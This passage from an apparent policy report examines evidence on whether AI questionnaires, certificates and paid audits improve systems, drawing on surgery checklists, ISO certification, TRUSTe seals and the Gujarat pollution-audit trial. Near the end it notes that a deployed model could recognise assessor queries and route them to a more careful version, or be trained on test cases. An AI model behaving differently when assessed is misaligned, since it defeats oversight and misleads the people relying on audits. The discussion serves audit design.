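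Few employers published the required documents. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators check 391 employers. They found audit summaries from 18, about 5 percent, and notices to applicants from 13. The other employers weren't necessarily breaking the law, because it covers only tools that largely replace or substantially assist human judgement, and each employer decides for itself whether its tools qualify. An outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer has no such tool, has decided that the law doesn't apply, or is ignoring it.

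This also makes the published audits less informative. An employer whose tool performs badly has a good reason to decide that the law doesn't cover it, so the 18 summaries probably come from tools with better results than most hiring tools in the city.

Enforcement did little to correct this. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city department responsible for the law. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors looked at the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. The department also relied heavily on complaints, although an applicant who was never told about a tool has little reason to complain about it. The law may still have had effects that don't show up in counts of published documents, such as persuading some employers to stop using a doubtful tool.

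Before launching an automated system that makes or supports administrative decisions about people, a Canadian federal department must complete a questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, and publish the results. The score puts the system in one of four impact levels, and higher levels bring stricter duties. At levels III and IV, for instance, a person must make the final decision.

This gives a department a reason to think about the questions before it finishes the design. The department might remove a sensitive type of data or let a caseworker make the final decision. But it could also describe the same system more favourably. The scoring makes that tempting, because a department that earns at least 80 percent of the points for safeguards gets a 15 percent reduction in its impact score. A system at 55 percent, which is level III, would drop to about 47 percent and level II, where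 the final decision can be automatic. This is another form of compensation, and it makes sense if the safeguards work, but the score depends on the department's own account of them.

A published assessment is good evidence that a department completed the form. To learn whether the form changed the system, someone would have to compare the system's design before the department saw the questions with the design it launched, or compare similar systems that were and were not subject to the rule.

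### Changes to the system

The best evidence of products changing comes from published test results. In 2018 the Gender Shades study tested commercial software that guesses a person's gender from a photograph. As Boyd notes, error rates reached 34.7 percent for darker-skinned women but stayed below 1 percent for lighter-skinned men. The study named the companies as IBM, Microsoft and Megvii, the maker of Face++. Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018 with the same photographs and added two companies, as they report in *Actionable Auditing* (2019).

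| Product | Errors for darker-skinned women, first test | August 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Amazon | Not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | Not tested | 22.5% |

All three named companies released new versions of their products within seven months of the original audit, and all three products improved most for the group they had served worst. None of the studies of codes, datasheets and checklists measured changes like these in how products behaved.

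It is less certain that publication caused the changes. If the whole industry had been improving quickly, the three products would have improved anyway. The results for Amazon and Kairos count against this, because in August 2018 their products still made errors at rates similar to those of the named products before publication. But Raji and Buolamwini had no earlier results for these two companies, whose products might have started out even worse and improved just as much. With only three named companies and two others, ordinary differences between firms could also explain part of the contrast. And the named companies might already have been working on new versions when the first results appeared.

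The companies also knew which photographs the researchers had used, so a new set would have given stronger evidence. The study design can't separate the effect of the test from the effect of the press coverage, which would matter to a scheme owner deciding whether to publish its results.

Even with these doubts, the study suggests why published tests may work better than questionnaires. The results identified a product and gave a number that the company could try to improve, and anyone could see whether it had. The Responsible AI Institute's 2022 scheme kept detailed scores from the public, so a hiring tool with a poor fairness score would have faced little of the pressure that IBM did.

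In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) tried a more thorough alternative to a questionnaire. Outside assessors interview everyone from executives to the people a system affects, and collect data, code and documents. They then grade the system at each stage of its life, from the original idea to monitoring after release, on a four-level scale from "Lagging" to "Industry-Leading". Each topic gets separate grades for process and outcome. For example, one grade covers whether the team studied how people do the job without AI, and another covers whether the system fits the organisation's work better than the existing method. A team could do well on the first and badly on the second, and a single score for good practice would hide that difference.

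Two of the researchers tried the framework on two real systems. They interviewed four employees of a private firm about its tool for tagging business documents, and seven people about a tool to help a public agency allocate housing assistance. The interviews revealed problems that a developer might not volunteer on a form. The firm had built its tagging tool largely because managers wanted to show that they were doing something with AI. The team hadn't properly consulted the staff who were supposed to use it, and one designer described "building something that no one was asking for". At the housing agency, one staff member wanted to know what effect the tool had on people but had no way to find out.

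The trials also showed that even honest answers can be unreliable. Three successive teams had worked on the housing tool, and staff had forgotten or never known why others made particular choices. One end user found the questions so far from their usual work that they didn't know whether their answers had helped. If a developer's current staff fill in a questionnaire alone, they may describe old decisions with more confidence than they should.

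Kim and colleagues tested only half of what they had designed, because they collected no information on outcomes in either trial, such as the data used or how well the models performed. The separate outcome grades therefore remain largely untried. Both trials assessed existing work, and the firm had already retired its tool. Nobody checked later whether the organisations acted on the assessors' findings. The trials show that trained interviewers can find problems, but not that finding them leads to better systems.

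Kim and colleagues also interviewed six experts in AI assurance, auditing or governance, who mostly expected the framework to help. The experts had seen only a ten-minute presentation of it, so their view is weak evidence. One of them, a lawyer at a car company, couldn't imagine any organisation they had worked for volunteering for an outside assessment. If that attitude is common, even an effective scheme would change little until buyers or governments required it.

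### Effects on people and the missing studies

None of this research, even the work on facial analysis, measured whether people affected by AI systems fared better. More accurate facial analysis software could spare a customer an embarrassing mistake, but it could also help a shop track people who don't want to be tracked. An assessor would have to observe the people as well as the software to learn which effect was larger.

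Defenders of questionnaires can reasonably reply that the lack of evidence may reflect a lack of studies, so it doesn't show that questionnaires don't work. An earlier review led by Kuehnert found that about two-thirds of tools for responsible AI came without even suggestive evidence that they were usable or effective. The existing experiments are also so small that they could miss a worthwhile benefit, and Kim and colleagues note that outsiders often can't get the data needed to measure outcomes.

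This reply justifies more research, but it doesn't help a hospital that has to choose a diagnostic tool now. It also applies equally to confident claims that questionnaires do harm. Madaio and colleagues recorded fears that teams would manipulate the answers, and Balayn and colleagues saw signs of a checkbox culture, but neither study showed that systems got worse. A scheme owner that sells certificates on the promise of better systems still bears more of the burden of proof, particularly because it has access to developers that most researchers lack.

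According to Kim and colleagues, a real test would require a randomised study over several years, in which some organisations go through the process, carry out the recommendations and return for later assessments. A scheme owner with more applicants than it can assess could do this without refusing anyone. It could draw lots to decide which developers go first, and have an independent laboratory run the same tests on every system a year later. The comparison would have to include developers that started the process and gave up. Otherwise the scheme might look effective only because careless firms had dropped out.

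Such a study would need many more systems than the ones above. Suppose 40 percent of loan models have a serious fault that the laboratory can detect. The study would need about 80 models in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a drop to 20 percent. Detecting a drop to 30 percent would take about 350 in each group, which may be more than a single scheme could recruit.

Measuring the effect on loan applicants would be harder still, because each bank would first have to find out how many of its refusals were mistakes. It could do so by lending to a small random sample of the people its model would refuse. The bank would lose money on some of those loans, but the share who repaid would give a direct estimate. Researchers could then compare that estimate between banks that had answered the questionnaire and banks that had not yet answered it.

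## What checklists and certificates achieved in other fields

Hospitals and factories adopted checklists and certificates long before AI developers did, and researchers have measured how deaths, infections and pollution changed afterwards. Surgery provides the best evidence that a list of simple questions can protect people, but also shows how easily the benefit can disappear.

### Surgery

The World Health Organization (WHO) publishes a 19-item safety checklist that surgical teams go through aloud before the anaesthetic, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the operating room. The teams confirm the patient's identity and the site of the operation, check that any antibiotics were given within the previous hour, and count the needles and sponges. Everyone also gives their name and role.

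*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) compared 3,733 patients treated before eight hospitals introduced a surgical checklist with 3,955 treated afterwards. The hospitals were in eight countries, four rich and four poorer. Deaths fell by nearly half and major complications by more than a third. Within a few years, almost 6,000 hospitals were using the checklist or had expressed interest in it.

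Ontario then required its hospitals to report publicly how often they used a surgical checklist. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared deaths and complications at 101 hospitals in the three months before adoption and the three months after. It found no significant change in either, with data on more than 215,000 operations.

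Haugen, Søfteland and colleagues ran a randomised trial at two hospitals in Norway, reported in *Effect of the World Health Organization Checklist on Patient Outcomes*. They drew lots to decide the order in which five surgical specialties would start using the checklist. In this design, called a stepped-wedge trial, every group eventually gets the checklist, and those still waiting serve as a comparison, which helps separate the checklist's effect from any general improvement over time.

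| Study | Comparison | Deaths | Complications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haynes and colleagues | Eight hospitals, before and after | 1.5% to 0.8% | 11.0% to 7.0% |
| Urbach and colleagues | 101 hospitals, before and after | 0.71% to 0.65% (not significant) | 3.86% to 3.82% (not significant) |
| Haugen and colleagues | Five specialties, starting in random order | 1.6% to 1.0% (not significant) | 19.9% to 12.4% |

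The Norwegian complication rates are higher partly because they include minor complications.

### Why the surgical results differ

The Ontario study was large enough to detect an effect like the one in 2009. If the list had cut deaths by the same proportion, Ontario's rate would have dropped from 0.71 to about 0.38 percent. The result isn't explained by Ontario's patients being at lower risk on average, since about 60 percent had day surgery. Those who stayed in hospital were at least as likely to die as the patients in the 2009 study, but their death rate was 1.71 percent before adoption and 1.58 percent afterwards, which could be a chance difference.

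At one hospital in the 2009 study, the share of patients who got antibiotics at the right time rose from 30 to 96 percent, and surgical site infections fell from 20.5 to 3.6 percent. Staff there had often skipped a step that works, and the checklist got them to do it. At another hospital, 94 percent of patients already received all six of the safety steps that Haynes and colleagues tracked, and this figure hardly changed. Complications still fell from 11.6 to 7.0 percent. Better teamwork may be the reason, but staff might also have taken more care because they knew they were being studied. Complications fell just as clearly when no observer was in the room, which counts against that explanation but doesn't rule it out.

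The hospitals also introduced the checklist in different ways. Each of the eight hospitals in the 2009 study had a local project leader, a full-time data collector, information about its own weak points and a visit from the lead researchers. Most Ontario hospitals offered staff some training or other support, but the province didn't require team training. Ontario hospitals reported using the checklist in at least 98 percent of operations from mid-2010 on, but many teams may have completed it without really using it. Lucian Leape, a patient-safety researcher at Harvard, wrote an editorial on the Ontario study, which The Hospitalist covered under the headline *Self-reported '100%' compliance unlikely*. In Norway, operating-room nurses recorded that teams completed all three parts in only 73 percent of operations, yet complications fell by more than a third. Because people in the room recorded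 the Norwegian figure, it may reflect more real use than Ontario's self-reported 98 percent.

The Norwegian trial has weaknesses too. After the list's introduction, the complication rate was 12.4 percent across all operations and 11.5 percent when teams completed the whole list. These figures imply a rate of about 15 percent for the 820 operations in which teams skipped some or all of it, still well below the original 19.9 percent. Partial use may have helped, but the mix of patients had also changed, with orthopaedic operations rising from 33 to 55 percent of the total. *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved*, a 2016 review of 25 studies, criticised the trial for such imbalances. Haugen and colleagues adjusted for the type of surgery and patients' health and still found a strong effect. But they drew lots among only five specialties, so chance could have strongly affected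 the results, and there were too few deaths, about 50 in total, to establish whether the list saves lives.

A newer study of bowel surgery suggests that a checklist's effect depends heavily on the support around it. In *Optimizing intraoperative conditions in patients undergoing elective colorectal surgery*, de Wit, Huisman and colleagues (2025) had surgical teams at ten hospitals check for six risks, such as low body temperature, just before they rejoined the bowel. Some hospitals used only this checklist. The others also agreed on ways to prevent each risk and got regular feedback on how well they followed them. Complications occurred in 26.6 percent of patients at the checklist-only hospitals and 18.3 percent at the others. The checklist-only teams found as many risks at the end of the study as at the beginning, so filling in the list repeatedly hadn't taught them to prevent the risks.

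But De Wit and colleagues didn't assign hospitals at random. Patients averaged 1.81 risks with the checklist alone and 1.63 with the added support. This difference seems too small to explain the whole gap in complications, so the hospitals probably differed in other ways too.

Reviews of the wider research are less favorable than the 2009 results. According to a summary by AHRQ PSNet, a US government site on patient safety, the 2016 review found that complications fell in resource-poor settings but the list didn't appear to be effective in developed countries. The most recent large review of the list itself, *Effect of the surgical safety checklist on provider and patient outcomes* (2022), covered 300 studies. Only 38 percent described how teams completed the list. Among those that did, the benefits were clearer for communication and safety culture than for complications and deaths.

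*Interventions to reduce postoperative mortality in low- and middle-income countries* (Phelan, Agbeko and Aregawi, June 2026) reviewed 18 randomised trials of ways to prevent deaths after surgery. Four found a significant reduction, but none of these tested the surgical checklist. The 2009 study found its largest gains in low- and middle-income countries, so the lack of a successful randomised trial of the checklist there is an important gap.

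### Certified management systems

The surgical checklist applies to one operation at a time, and nobody gets a certificate for using it. ISO 9001, a standard for quality management, and ISO 14001, a standard for environmental management, are closer to what AI certifiers offer. Both require an organisation to set goals, assign responsibilities, keep records and correct faults, and outside auditors check that it does. Neither sets a limit on defects or pollution. ISO/IEC 42001 applies the same approach to AI.

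Some studies of these standards have found gains. In *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance* (2005), Potoski and Prakash examined more than 3,700 American facilities and found that joining ISO 14001 improved their compliance with clean-air law. In *Covenants with Weak Swords* (2005), they found that certified facilities also cut their emissions more than others did, after allowing for differences in earlier emissions and compliance. The "weak sword" is the outside audit, which seems to have helped even though companies don't have to publish the results.

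*Quality Management and Job Quality* (Levine and Toffel, 2010) compared companies in California that adopted ISO 9001 with similar companies that didn't, using a sample of nearly 1,000. The adopters were much more likely to stay in business, and those that survived had faster growth in sales, jobs and pay. Their injury rates fell slightly, but the total cost of injuries didn't. The study didn't measure whether customers got better products, which is what a buyer would expect a quality certificate to mean.

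Other researchers found decoupling, or adoption on paper only. In *Decoupling of Standard Implementation from Certification* (2011), Aravind and Christmann compared ISO 14001 facilities by how thoroughly they had put the standard into practice. All held the same certificate, but the facilities that had implemented the standard well improved their environmental performance more than the others. Boiral's *Corporate Greening Through ISO 14001* (2007) examined nine certified organisations and described much of their behaviour as ceremonial. The organisations produced what auditors expected to see, which often had little connection to daily work. Boiral later compared companies preparing for an ISO audit to students cramming for an exam.

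These findings are compatible with the gains that Potoski and Prakash reported. If half of all certified factories cut their emissions by 20 percent and the other half changed nothing, the average cut would be 10 percent. A study of the average would correctly find a benefit, but someone who lived next to a certified factory couldn't tell from the certificate whether that factory had cut its emissions.

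### Responsible Care

The American chemical industry's trade association launched the Responsible Care programme in 1989, five years after a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Members had to adopt codes of practice on matters such as preventing pollution and accidents. In the early years, they assessed their own progress without outside verification, and the association didn't expel companies that fell short.

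*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) used government records of toxic releases from 1987 to 1996 to compare members of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation program, with other chemical companies. Members were improving more slowly than non-members. A later study by Gamper-Rabindran and Finger compared members' plants with statistically similar non-member plants and found that members' pollution, weighted by toxicity, rose by about 16 percent relative to the others.

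Membership might have relieved pressure on companies to improve by giving them something to show regulators and neighbours. The companies that joined might also have had harder problems to fix. In either case, a buyer who took membership as a sign of a cleaner company would have been misled. These results apply to any AI scheme that publishes developers' answers without checking them, though not to Responsible Care in its present form, because it later introduced outside certification.

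### Why certified firms can look better without improving

Good companies may be more willing to seek certificates because they need to change less to get one. This effect, called selection, can be misleading. In a hypothetical group of 200 factories, half are careful and break pollution rules twice a year, and half are careless and break them six times. A certificate goes to 80 of the careful factories and 20 of the careless ones, and nobody changes anything. The certified factories will average 2.8 violations a year and the others 5.2. A researcher could truthfully report that certified factories break the rules 46 percent less often, even though certification didn't prevent any violations.

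A buyer can still use this certificate, because 80 percent of certified factories are careful and only 20 percent of the others are. The market for lemons needs only this kind of sorting. But if a government made the certificate compulsory to reduce pollution, it would prevent no violations, and once all 200 factories held the certificate, buyers couldn't use it to find the careful ones.

Voluntary schemes can also attract worse performers. Lenox and Nash found in 2003 that Responsible Care tended to attract companies that polluted more, probably because they had more to gain from a better reputation. An AI company facing criticism over discrimination might want a fairness certificate for the same reason. If a scheme is cheap to join and hard to fail, companies with its certificate could have more problems on average than those without it.

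Researchers can reduce the problem by following the same firms over time and comparing them with similar firms that never sought certification. Potoski and Prakash tried to correct for the decision to join, and Levine and Toffel matched companies. But matching accounts only for differences recorded in the data. A company that hires a better manager may seek a certificate and improve for the same reason, while a company close to bankruptcy is unlikely to pay for one. Such differences could explain part of the adopters' higher survival rate. Drawing lots, as in Norway, avoids the problem, but no scheme owner seems to have done this with either standard's certificates.

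### When a list works

The surgical studies suggest five conditions under which a checklist is likely to help. These are reasonable inferences from where checklists succeeded and failed, but nobody has tested the conditions one at a time. A typical questionnaire on AI principles meets few of them.

| Condition | Surgical checklist | Questionnaire on AI principles |
|---|---|---|
| The steps are known to help | Antibiotics at the right time prevent infections | Mostly untested steps, such as having a discrimination expert on the team |
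| The list is short | 19 items at three points | 89 scored questions in the Responsible AI Institute's 2022 scheme |
| People use it at the moment of action | Just before the first cut | Usually after the developer has built the system |
| Someone present sees whether the step is done | The whole team hears each answer | An auditor reads documents later |
| Someone counts the outcome | Deaths and complications within 30 days | Seldom anyone |

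It matters most that a checklist's steps are known to work, because a list can only get people to do what is on it. Haynes and colleagues cite earlier research in which well-timed antibiotics cut infections by 33 to 88 percent. Surgeons therefore knew that the step worked and only needed help doing it every time. Few questions about fairness or explainability have comparable evidence to support them.

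The type of step may matter as well. *Maximizing Surgical Success by Aligning Interventions to Outcomes* (2025), a review of 575 studies, found that changes to how people work, including new technology and memory aids, generally improved surgical results more than education and policies did. Education and policies were the most common interventions, but they mainly improved outcomes such as workplace culture. AI questionnaires also give a lot of credit for training and written policies, perhaps because these are easy to document.

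The evidence for keeping lists short is weaker. When the Harvard School of Public Health announced the 2009 results, it quoted the advice that checklists must be short, extremely simple and carefully tested in the real world. But Urbach and colleagues point out that a more comprehensive Dutch system, which used several checklists from before the operation until the patient went home, achieved similar results. Total length may matter less than how many items each person handles at a time.

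A checklist is useful as a reminder only if people complete it while they can still correct mistakes. Surgeons who find before the first cut that a patient has had no antibiotics can still give them. The bowel-surgery checklist came much later in the operation, when the team could note a mistake in the timing of antibiotics, one of the six risks on the list, but could no longer correct it. Most AI questionnaires have the same weakness. A developer who learns from a certifier's form that the training data included few self-employed people may have to rebuild a finished model, and so has a strong reason to explain the problem away. Canada's impact assessment is better timed, because departments must complete it before launch.

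An observer helps in two ways. People find it harder to claim aloud that a step is complete when colleagues can see that it isn't, and a junior nurse can question a surgeon more easily when the checklist requires everyone to speak. A developer who fills in a form alone has neither safeguard, and an auditor who reads the form months later sees only the records the developer kept. The ISO standards do have outside auditors, but the companies they audit usually pay them.

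Counting outcomes can show that a checklist isn't working. Ontario's reported compliance looked excellent, and without the death records the province might have considered its policy a success. Outcome data can also lead people to improve a checklist. AHRQ PSNet's *Transforming team performance through reimplementation of the surgical safety checklist* describes two teaching hospitals that redesigned and reintroduced theirs. Their teams then completed more of it and followed it more closely, and an exploratory analysis suggested that patients did better too. If an AI certification scheme records only scores, the people running it can't tell from those records whether it needs a redesign.

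### Where the comparison is unfair to AI schemes

A surgical checklist reminds experts to do what they already know they should do, whereas a certificate informs outsiders. The checklist could save lives without helping a patient choose between two hospitals that both use it, while a certificate could help a buyer choose between two loan models without improving either, as in the factory example. Evidence that questionnaires don't change developers' behaviour would therefore count against only one reason for having them. The other reason, informing outsiders, depends on whether the score separates good systems from bad ones.

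When the WHO wrote its surgical checklist, surgeons also had decades of research on infection and anaesthesia, and they agreed that a patient's death was a bad outcome. AI developers have had much less time, and people disagree about what fairness requires. That is a good reason not to blame developers for lacking equally well-tested steps, but it doesn't make the present checklist questions more informative.

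Length and timing are also partly unfair tests of an AI checklist. A surgical team repeats its list several times a day, so 89 questions would be far too many, but a developer who answers them once a year has the time. One useful answer could also affect millions of later decisions. For choices that developers make once, such as whether to build a system, a long discussion may be better than a short list.

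Other parts of AI development are much more like surgery. A bank that updates its loan model every month repeats the same steps each time, and some of them have an obvious purpose. Before each release, an engineer and a colleague could confirm aloud that the tests ran on this exact version, that the refusal notices still match the factors the model uses, that someone has checked the results for self-employed applicants, and that staff can restore the old version within an hour. The bank could then find out whether the list worked by comparing how many faulty releases reached customers before and after introducing it, though the list would cover only a small part of the OECD principles.

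## Whether assessors can be relied on when the developer pays

The developer usually chooses the assessor, pays the fee and can hire someone else the following year. Assessors therefore risk losing a client if they fail its system, and they may never hear from the people harmed by a system they pass. Even a scheme with good tests can issue misleading certificates if these incentives lead assessors to report better results than they found.

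### How the fee can affect the result

Suppose an assessor earns $50,000 a year from a bank and expects to keep the contract for another four years. If failing the bank's faulty loan model means losing the contract, it costs the assessor $200,000. Passing the model costs nothing unless somebody discovers the fault and blames the assessor. If the chance of that is 5 percent, the penalty would have to exceed $4 million (200,000 / 0.05) before failing the model became cheaper than passing it.

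Letting developers choose and pay their assessors can distort results even when every assessor is honest. If a borderline model has a 30 percent chance of passing with any one assessor, a developer that tries up to three has a 66 percent chance of getting its certificate. Lenient assessors also keep more of their clients, so over time they carry out a larger share of the assessments.

In most auditing, the audited party pays the auditor, as developers did under the Responsible AI Institute's 2022 scheme. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) write in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that in every market they knew of, the audited party hired its auditor directly. They cite research on two credit-rating agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more where the agency paid by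 the companies seemed to have more business at stake.

Reputation can counter this pressure, because buyers give less weight to certificates from an assessor they know is lenient. Duflo and colleagues found some evidence in a related paper that auditors with a reputation for accuracy could charge more. But buyers may take years to learn which assessors are lenient, and an applicant refused a loan has no say in which assessor the bank hires.

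### Privacy seals for websites

TRUSTe, an American certifier, sold privacy seals that websites could display on their registration and payment pages. A seal cost up to $7,999 a year, and Microsoft and eBay both had one. Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, examined about half a million popular sites to see whether those with seals were safer. The data came from SiteAdvisor, a company whose software gave a new email address to each web form it found and counted the resulting junk mail. The software also installed programs that the sites offered and scanned them for spyware.

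| Sites | Number | Untrustworthy | Share untrustworthy |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a TRUSTe seal | 924 | 50 | 5.4% |
| Without a TRUSTe seal | 528,457 | 13,148 | 2.5% |
| With a BBBOnLine privacy seal | 287 | 3 | 1.0% |
| Without a BBBOnLine privacy seal | 529,094 | 13,196 | 2.5% |

A seal is a reason to trust a site more only if trustworthy sites are more likely to hold it than untrustworthy ones. Here, 0.17 percent of the trustworthy sites had a TRUSTe seal, compared with 0.38 percent of the untrustworthy ones. Most sites with the seal were safe, but seeing it should have made a visitor slightly more suspicious.

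SiteAdvisor's tests didn't match TRUSTe's standards, which mainly concerned privacy policies. A site could follow its policy and still flood its users with email. Edelman argues that the tests measured what mattered to most visitors, because they took the seal as a general sign of good practice. Edelman also sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board. But TRUSTe's sites still did worse when the comparison allowed for popularity, and when it covered only sites with sign-up forms or downloads.

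As with Responsible Care, the worst performers probably had the most to gain from joining, and they had little trouble getting a TRUSTe seal. TRUSTe relied mainly on applicants' self-assessments, as many AI questionnaires do. It had reportedly revoked only two certificates in ten years. It had received 3,416 complaints since January 2003 and concluded that none required a site to change anything.

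TRUSTe (2006) disputed an earlier version of the study, replying that 12 percent of applicants failed to earn a seal and that every certified site had to change something first. Both claims could be true without contradicting Edelman. The changes might have been to the wording of a privacy policy, and turning away 12 percent of applicants helps visitors only if those are the worst ones.

BBBOnLine also charged the sites it certified, up to $7,000 a year, so client payment can't be the whole explanation. Its checks were stricter. For example, applicants had to belong to the Better Business Bureau, a business association, and have a satisfactory record of handling complaints. Its sites did better than average, although with only three failures the difference could be due to chance. But BBBOnLine had issued only 631 seals, had a backlog of applicants and later stopped accepting new ones, while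 the more lenient TRUSTe had roughly 1,500 certified sites in early 2006.

In 2014 the US Federal Trade Commission brought a case against TRUSTe, alleging that it had told the public it rechecked every certified company each year but had skipped the check more than 1,000 times between 2006 and January 2013. TRUSTe settled for $200,000 and agreed not to misrepresent its certification process. The settlement was small compared with the possible income, since 1,000 renewals at even $1,000 each would have brought in $1 million. The case also shows that a rule requiring annual renewal isn't enough unless someone outside the scheme checks that the renewals take place.

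### A certified factory in Karachi

On 20 August 2012 the Italian company RINA certified Ali Enterprises, a clothing factory in Karachi, under SA8000, a standard for working conditions. Two inspectors had visited and found that it met the standard in nine areas, including health and safety. On 11 September a fire there killed more than 250 workers, according to Zaheer's (2012) *Italy-based firm under fire for Karachi factory disaster*. *Inspectors Certified Pakistani Factory as Safe Before Disaster*, from the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, reports that the building had barred windows and only one open exit.

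RINA maintained that the factory met the standard when it was audited, about two months before the fire, and that conditions had changed substantially since. If RINA was right, the certificate was out of date within weeks; if not, the inspectors missed dangers they could have found by trying the doors. A buyer with only the certificate couldn't have detected either problem.

The factory had been through other checks of the kind people now propose for AI. RINA worked under an accreditation agency, which Social Accountability International's *Q & A* (2012) identifies as Social Accountability Accreditation Services. The German retailer KiK, one of the factory's customers, had used a separate auditor. KiK said in *Factory Fire in Karachi* (2014) that this auditor had examined the factory four times, until no fire-safety findings were left.

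One disaster can't show how often certificates are wrong, and these accounts don't establish that a fee influenced RINA's inspectors. To find out whether the payment arrangement itself makes audits less honest, researchers would have to change it for some companies but not others.

### The Gujarat trial

Duflo and colleagues studied pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996 the state had required highly polluting plants to submit a yearly audit with readings from three visits. The plants hired and paid the auditors. The rules looked strict on paper. Auditors needed relevant degrees and had to renew their certification every two years, no firm could audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and the regulator could disqualify anyone who filed a false report.

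Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but taking and analysing all the samples at a typical textile plant would have cost about 40,000, so some auditors were probably reporting readings they had never taken.

The trial covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. The researchers chose about half of them at random for a reformed system with four changes:

1. Plants no longer chose their auditors. The researchers assigned them at random.
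2. A central fund paid each auditor a flat 45,000 rupees per plant, enough to cover proper measurement and a small profit.
3. Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 percent of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. The researchers called these visits back-checks.
4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the back-checks. The least accurate quarter got 35,000 rupees per audit and the most accurate half got 52,500.

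The other plants kept the old system. Late in the second year, the colleges also back-checked a sample of these plants, so the researchers could compare reported and actual pollution under both systems.

| | Old system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Airborne particle readings that auditors put just below the legal limit | 73% | 39% |
| Readings in the same range when the colleges measured | 19% | 14% |
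| Readings for all pollutants that auditors falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | About 5% |

Under the old system, auditors reported that 93 percent of plants met the limit for airborne particles, but the colleges found 59 percent above it. Auditors tended to invent figures slightly below the limit, presumably because these would attract less attention than very low ones. The reform cut false reports of compliance by about 80 percent.

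The reformed system made auditors' reports more honest, and not simply because more honest auditors preferred its terms. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems, and the same firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit when they worked under the reformed one.

About six months after the last audits, plants in the reformed group also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. For a common measure of organic waste in water, that would be a fall of about 43 milligrams per litre from an average of 191. The legal limit was 30, which helps explain why the share of readings within the limit hardly rose.

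Almost all of the improvement came from the dirtiest plants and from water pollution. The regulator seldom threatened to close a plant that was slightly over a limit, but it usually took severe action when pollution was more than ten times the limit. Honest reports therefore mattered most to the worst polluters. The average fall in pollution also depends partly on a few plants with extreme readings. When the researchers capped the highest 1 percent of readings, the estimated fall shrank to 0.11 standard deviations.

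The trial tested the four changes as a package, so it can't show how much each contributed. Reported pollution in the reformed group jumped when the bonuses began, which is weaker evidence that they helped. Two years may also have been too short for auditors and colleges to start colluding. The researchers tentatively put the cost at about $1,300 per plant and the benefit at $7,300.

### What an AI scheme could copy

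| Change in Gujarat | Version for AI | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice of auditor | The scheme owner draws an assessor from a list of qualified ones | Few people may understand a specialised system |
| Flat fee from a central fund | Developers pay the scheme owner, which pays the assessor whatever the result | The scheme owner also wants to keep its customers |
| Back-checks | A second assessor repeats a random fifth of the tests | Both assessors need access to the same version |
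| Bonuses for accuracy | Assessors earn more if a second assessor gets the same results | Agreement on matters of judgement isn't accuracy |

Back-checks would be the easiest to adopt, and they suit AI better than pollution in one respect. A factory's emissions change from day to day, but a bank can store the exact version of a loan model and have a second assessor run the same tests on it. If a scheme randomly back-checked a fifth of all assessments, an assessor who falsified ten reports a year would have an 89 percent chance of having at least one of them checked.

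Bonuses for agreeing with other assessors would work for a false positive rate, which two assessors can calculate from the same data. But if assessors were paid to agree on whether a refusal notice is "meaningful", they would learn to give the answer they expected from their colleagues.

The changes also depend on one another. Duflo and colleagues point out that back-checks alone give auditors only a weak reason to be honest if plants can still choose their auditors, because a reputation for leniency would keep attracting business. Higher fees alone would let auditors keep the extra money without doing better audits. A scheme owner that adopted only the cheapest of the changes couldn't count on the same results.

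Changing assessors every year would be wasteful for a complicated AI system, since each new assessor could need weeks to learn how it works. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where getting to know a client takes a lot of work. An assessor might stay with a bank for three years, for example, as long as the bank couldn't end the assignment early or choose the successor.

The law behind the Gujarat audits is the hardest part to copy, because AI certification is mostly voluntary. A plant that submitted no audit risked closure and the loss of its water and electricity, yet roughly 30 percent of the plants in the trial submitted none in a given year. Some of these had closed or were exempt, but the worst polluters may also have preferred risking a penalty to submitting an honest report. An AI developer that dislikes the assessor it has drawn can apply to another scheme, so developers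 can shop among schemes instead of assessors. Large buyers could limit this by accepting only certificates from schemes that choose the assessor themselves.

Someone also has to act on the reports. Gujarat's auditors reported to a regulator that could shut a plant down. If an AI assessor reports only to the developer, a more honest report may change nothing.

### What an assessor needs to see

An honest assessor can still miss a fault if the developer controls what the assessor sees. Documents are the easiest form of access to provide and the easiest to falsify. The audit reports in Gujarat followed a standard format and contained all the expected numbers, and only a second measurement revealed that many were wrong. A bank's file might likewise contain a complete report on a fairness test that used last year's model, or that nobody ran.

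With query access, an assessor can send applications to the model and see the decisions. This is much better evidence of behaviour, but it has blind spots too:

- Rare faults. Suppose the model wrongly refuses everyone from one small district, which accounts for one applicant in 100,000. A random sample of 10,000 applications has only about a 10 percent chance of including anyone from there.
- Substitution. The bank may know which queries come from the assessor and send them to a more careful version, much as Volkswagen's software recognised emissions tests.
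- Contaminated tests. If the developer trained the model on the assessor's test cases, a high score may reflect memory. The answers alone won't usually reveal this.
- Everything around the model. Loan officers may override its decisions, or the notices may never reach applicants.

Each gap requires a different kind of access. An assessor who can read the code may spot a rule about one district in minutes, but the same rule would be much harder to find if the model had learned it from data. Training records can show whether the test cases were in the training data. Logs of real decisions can show how often staff override the model, and interviews may show why they do.

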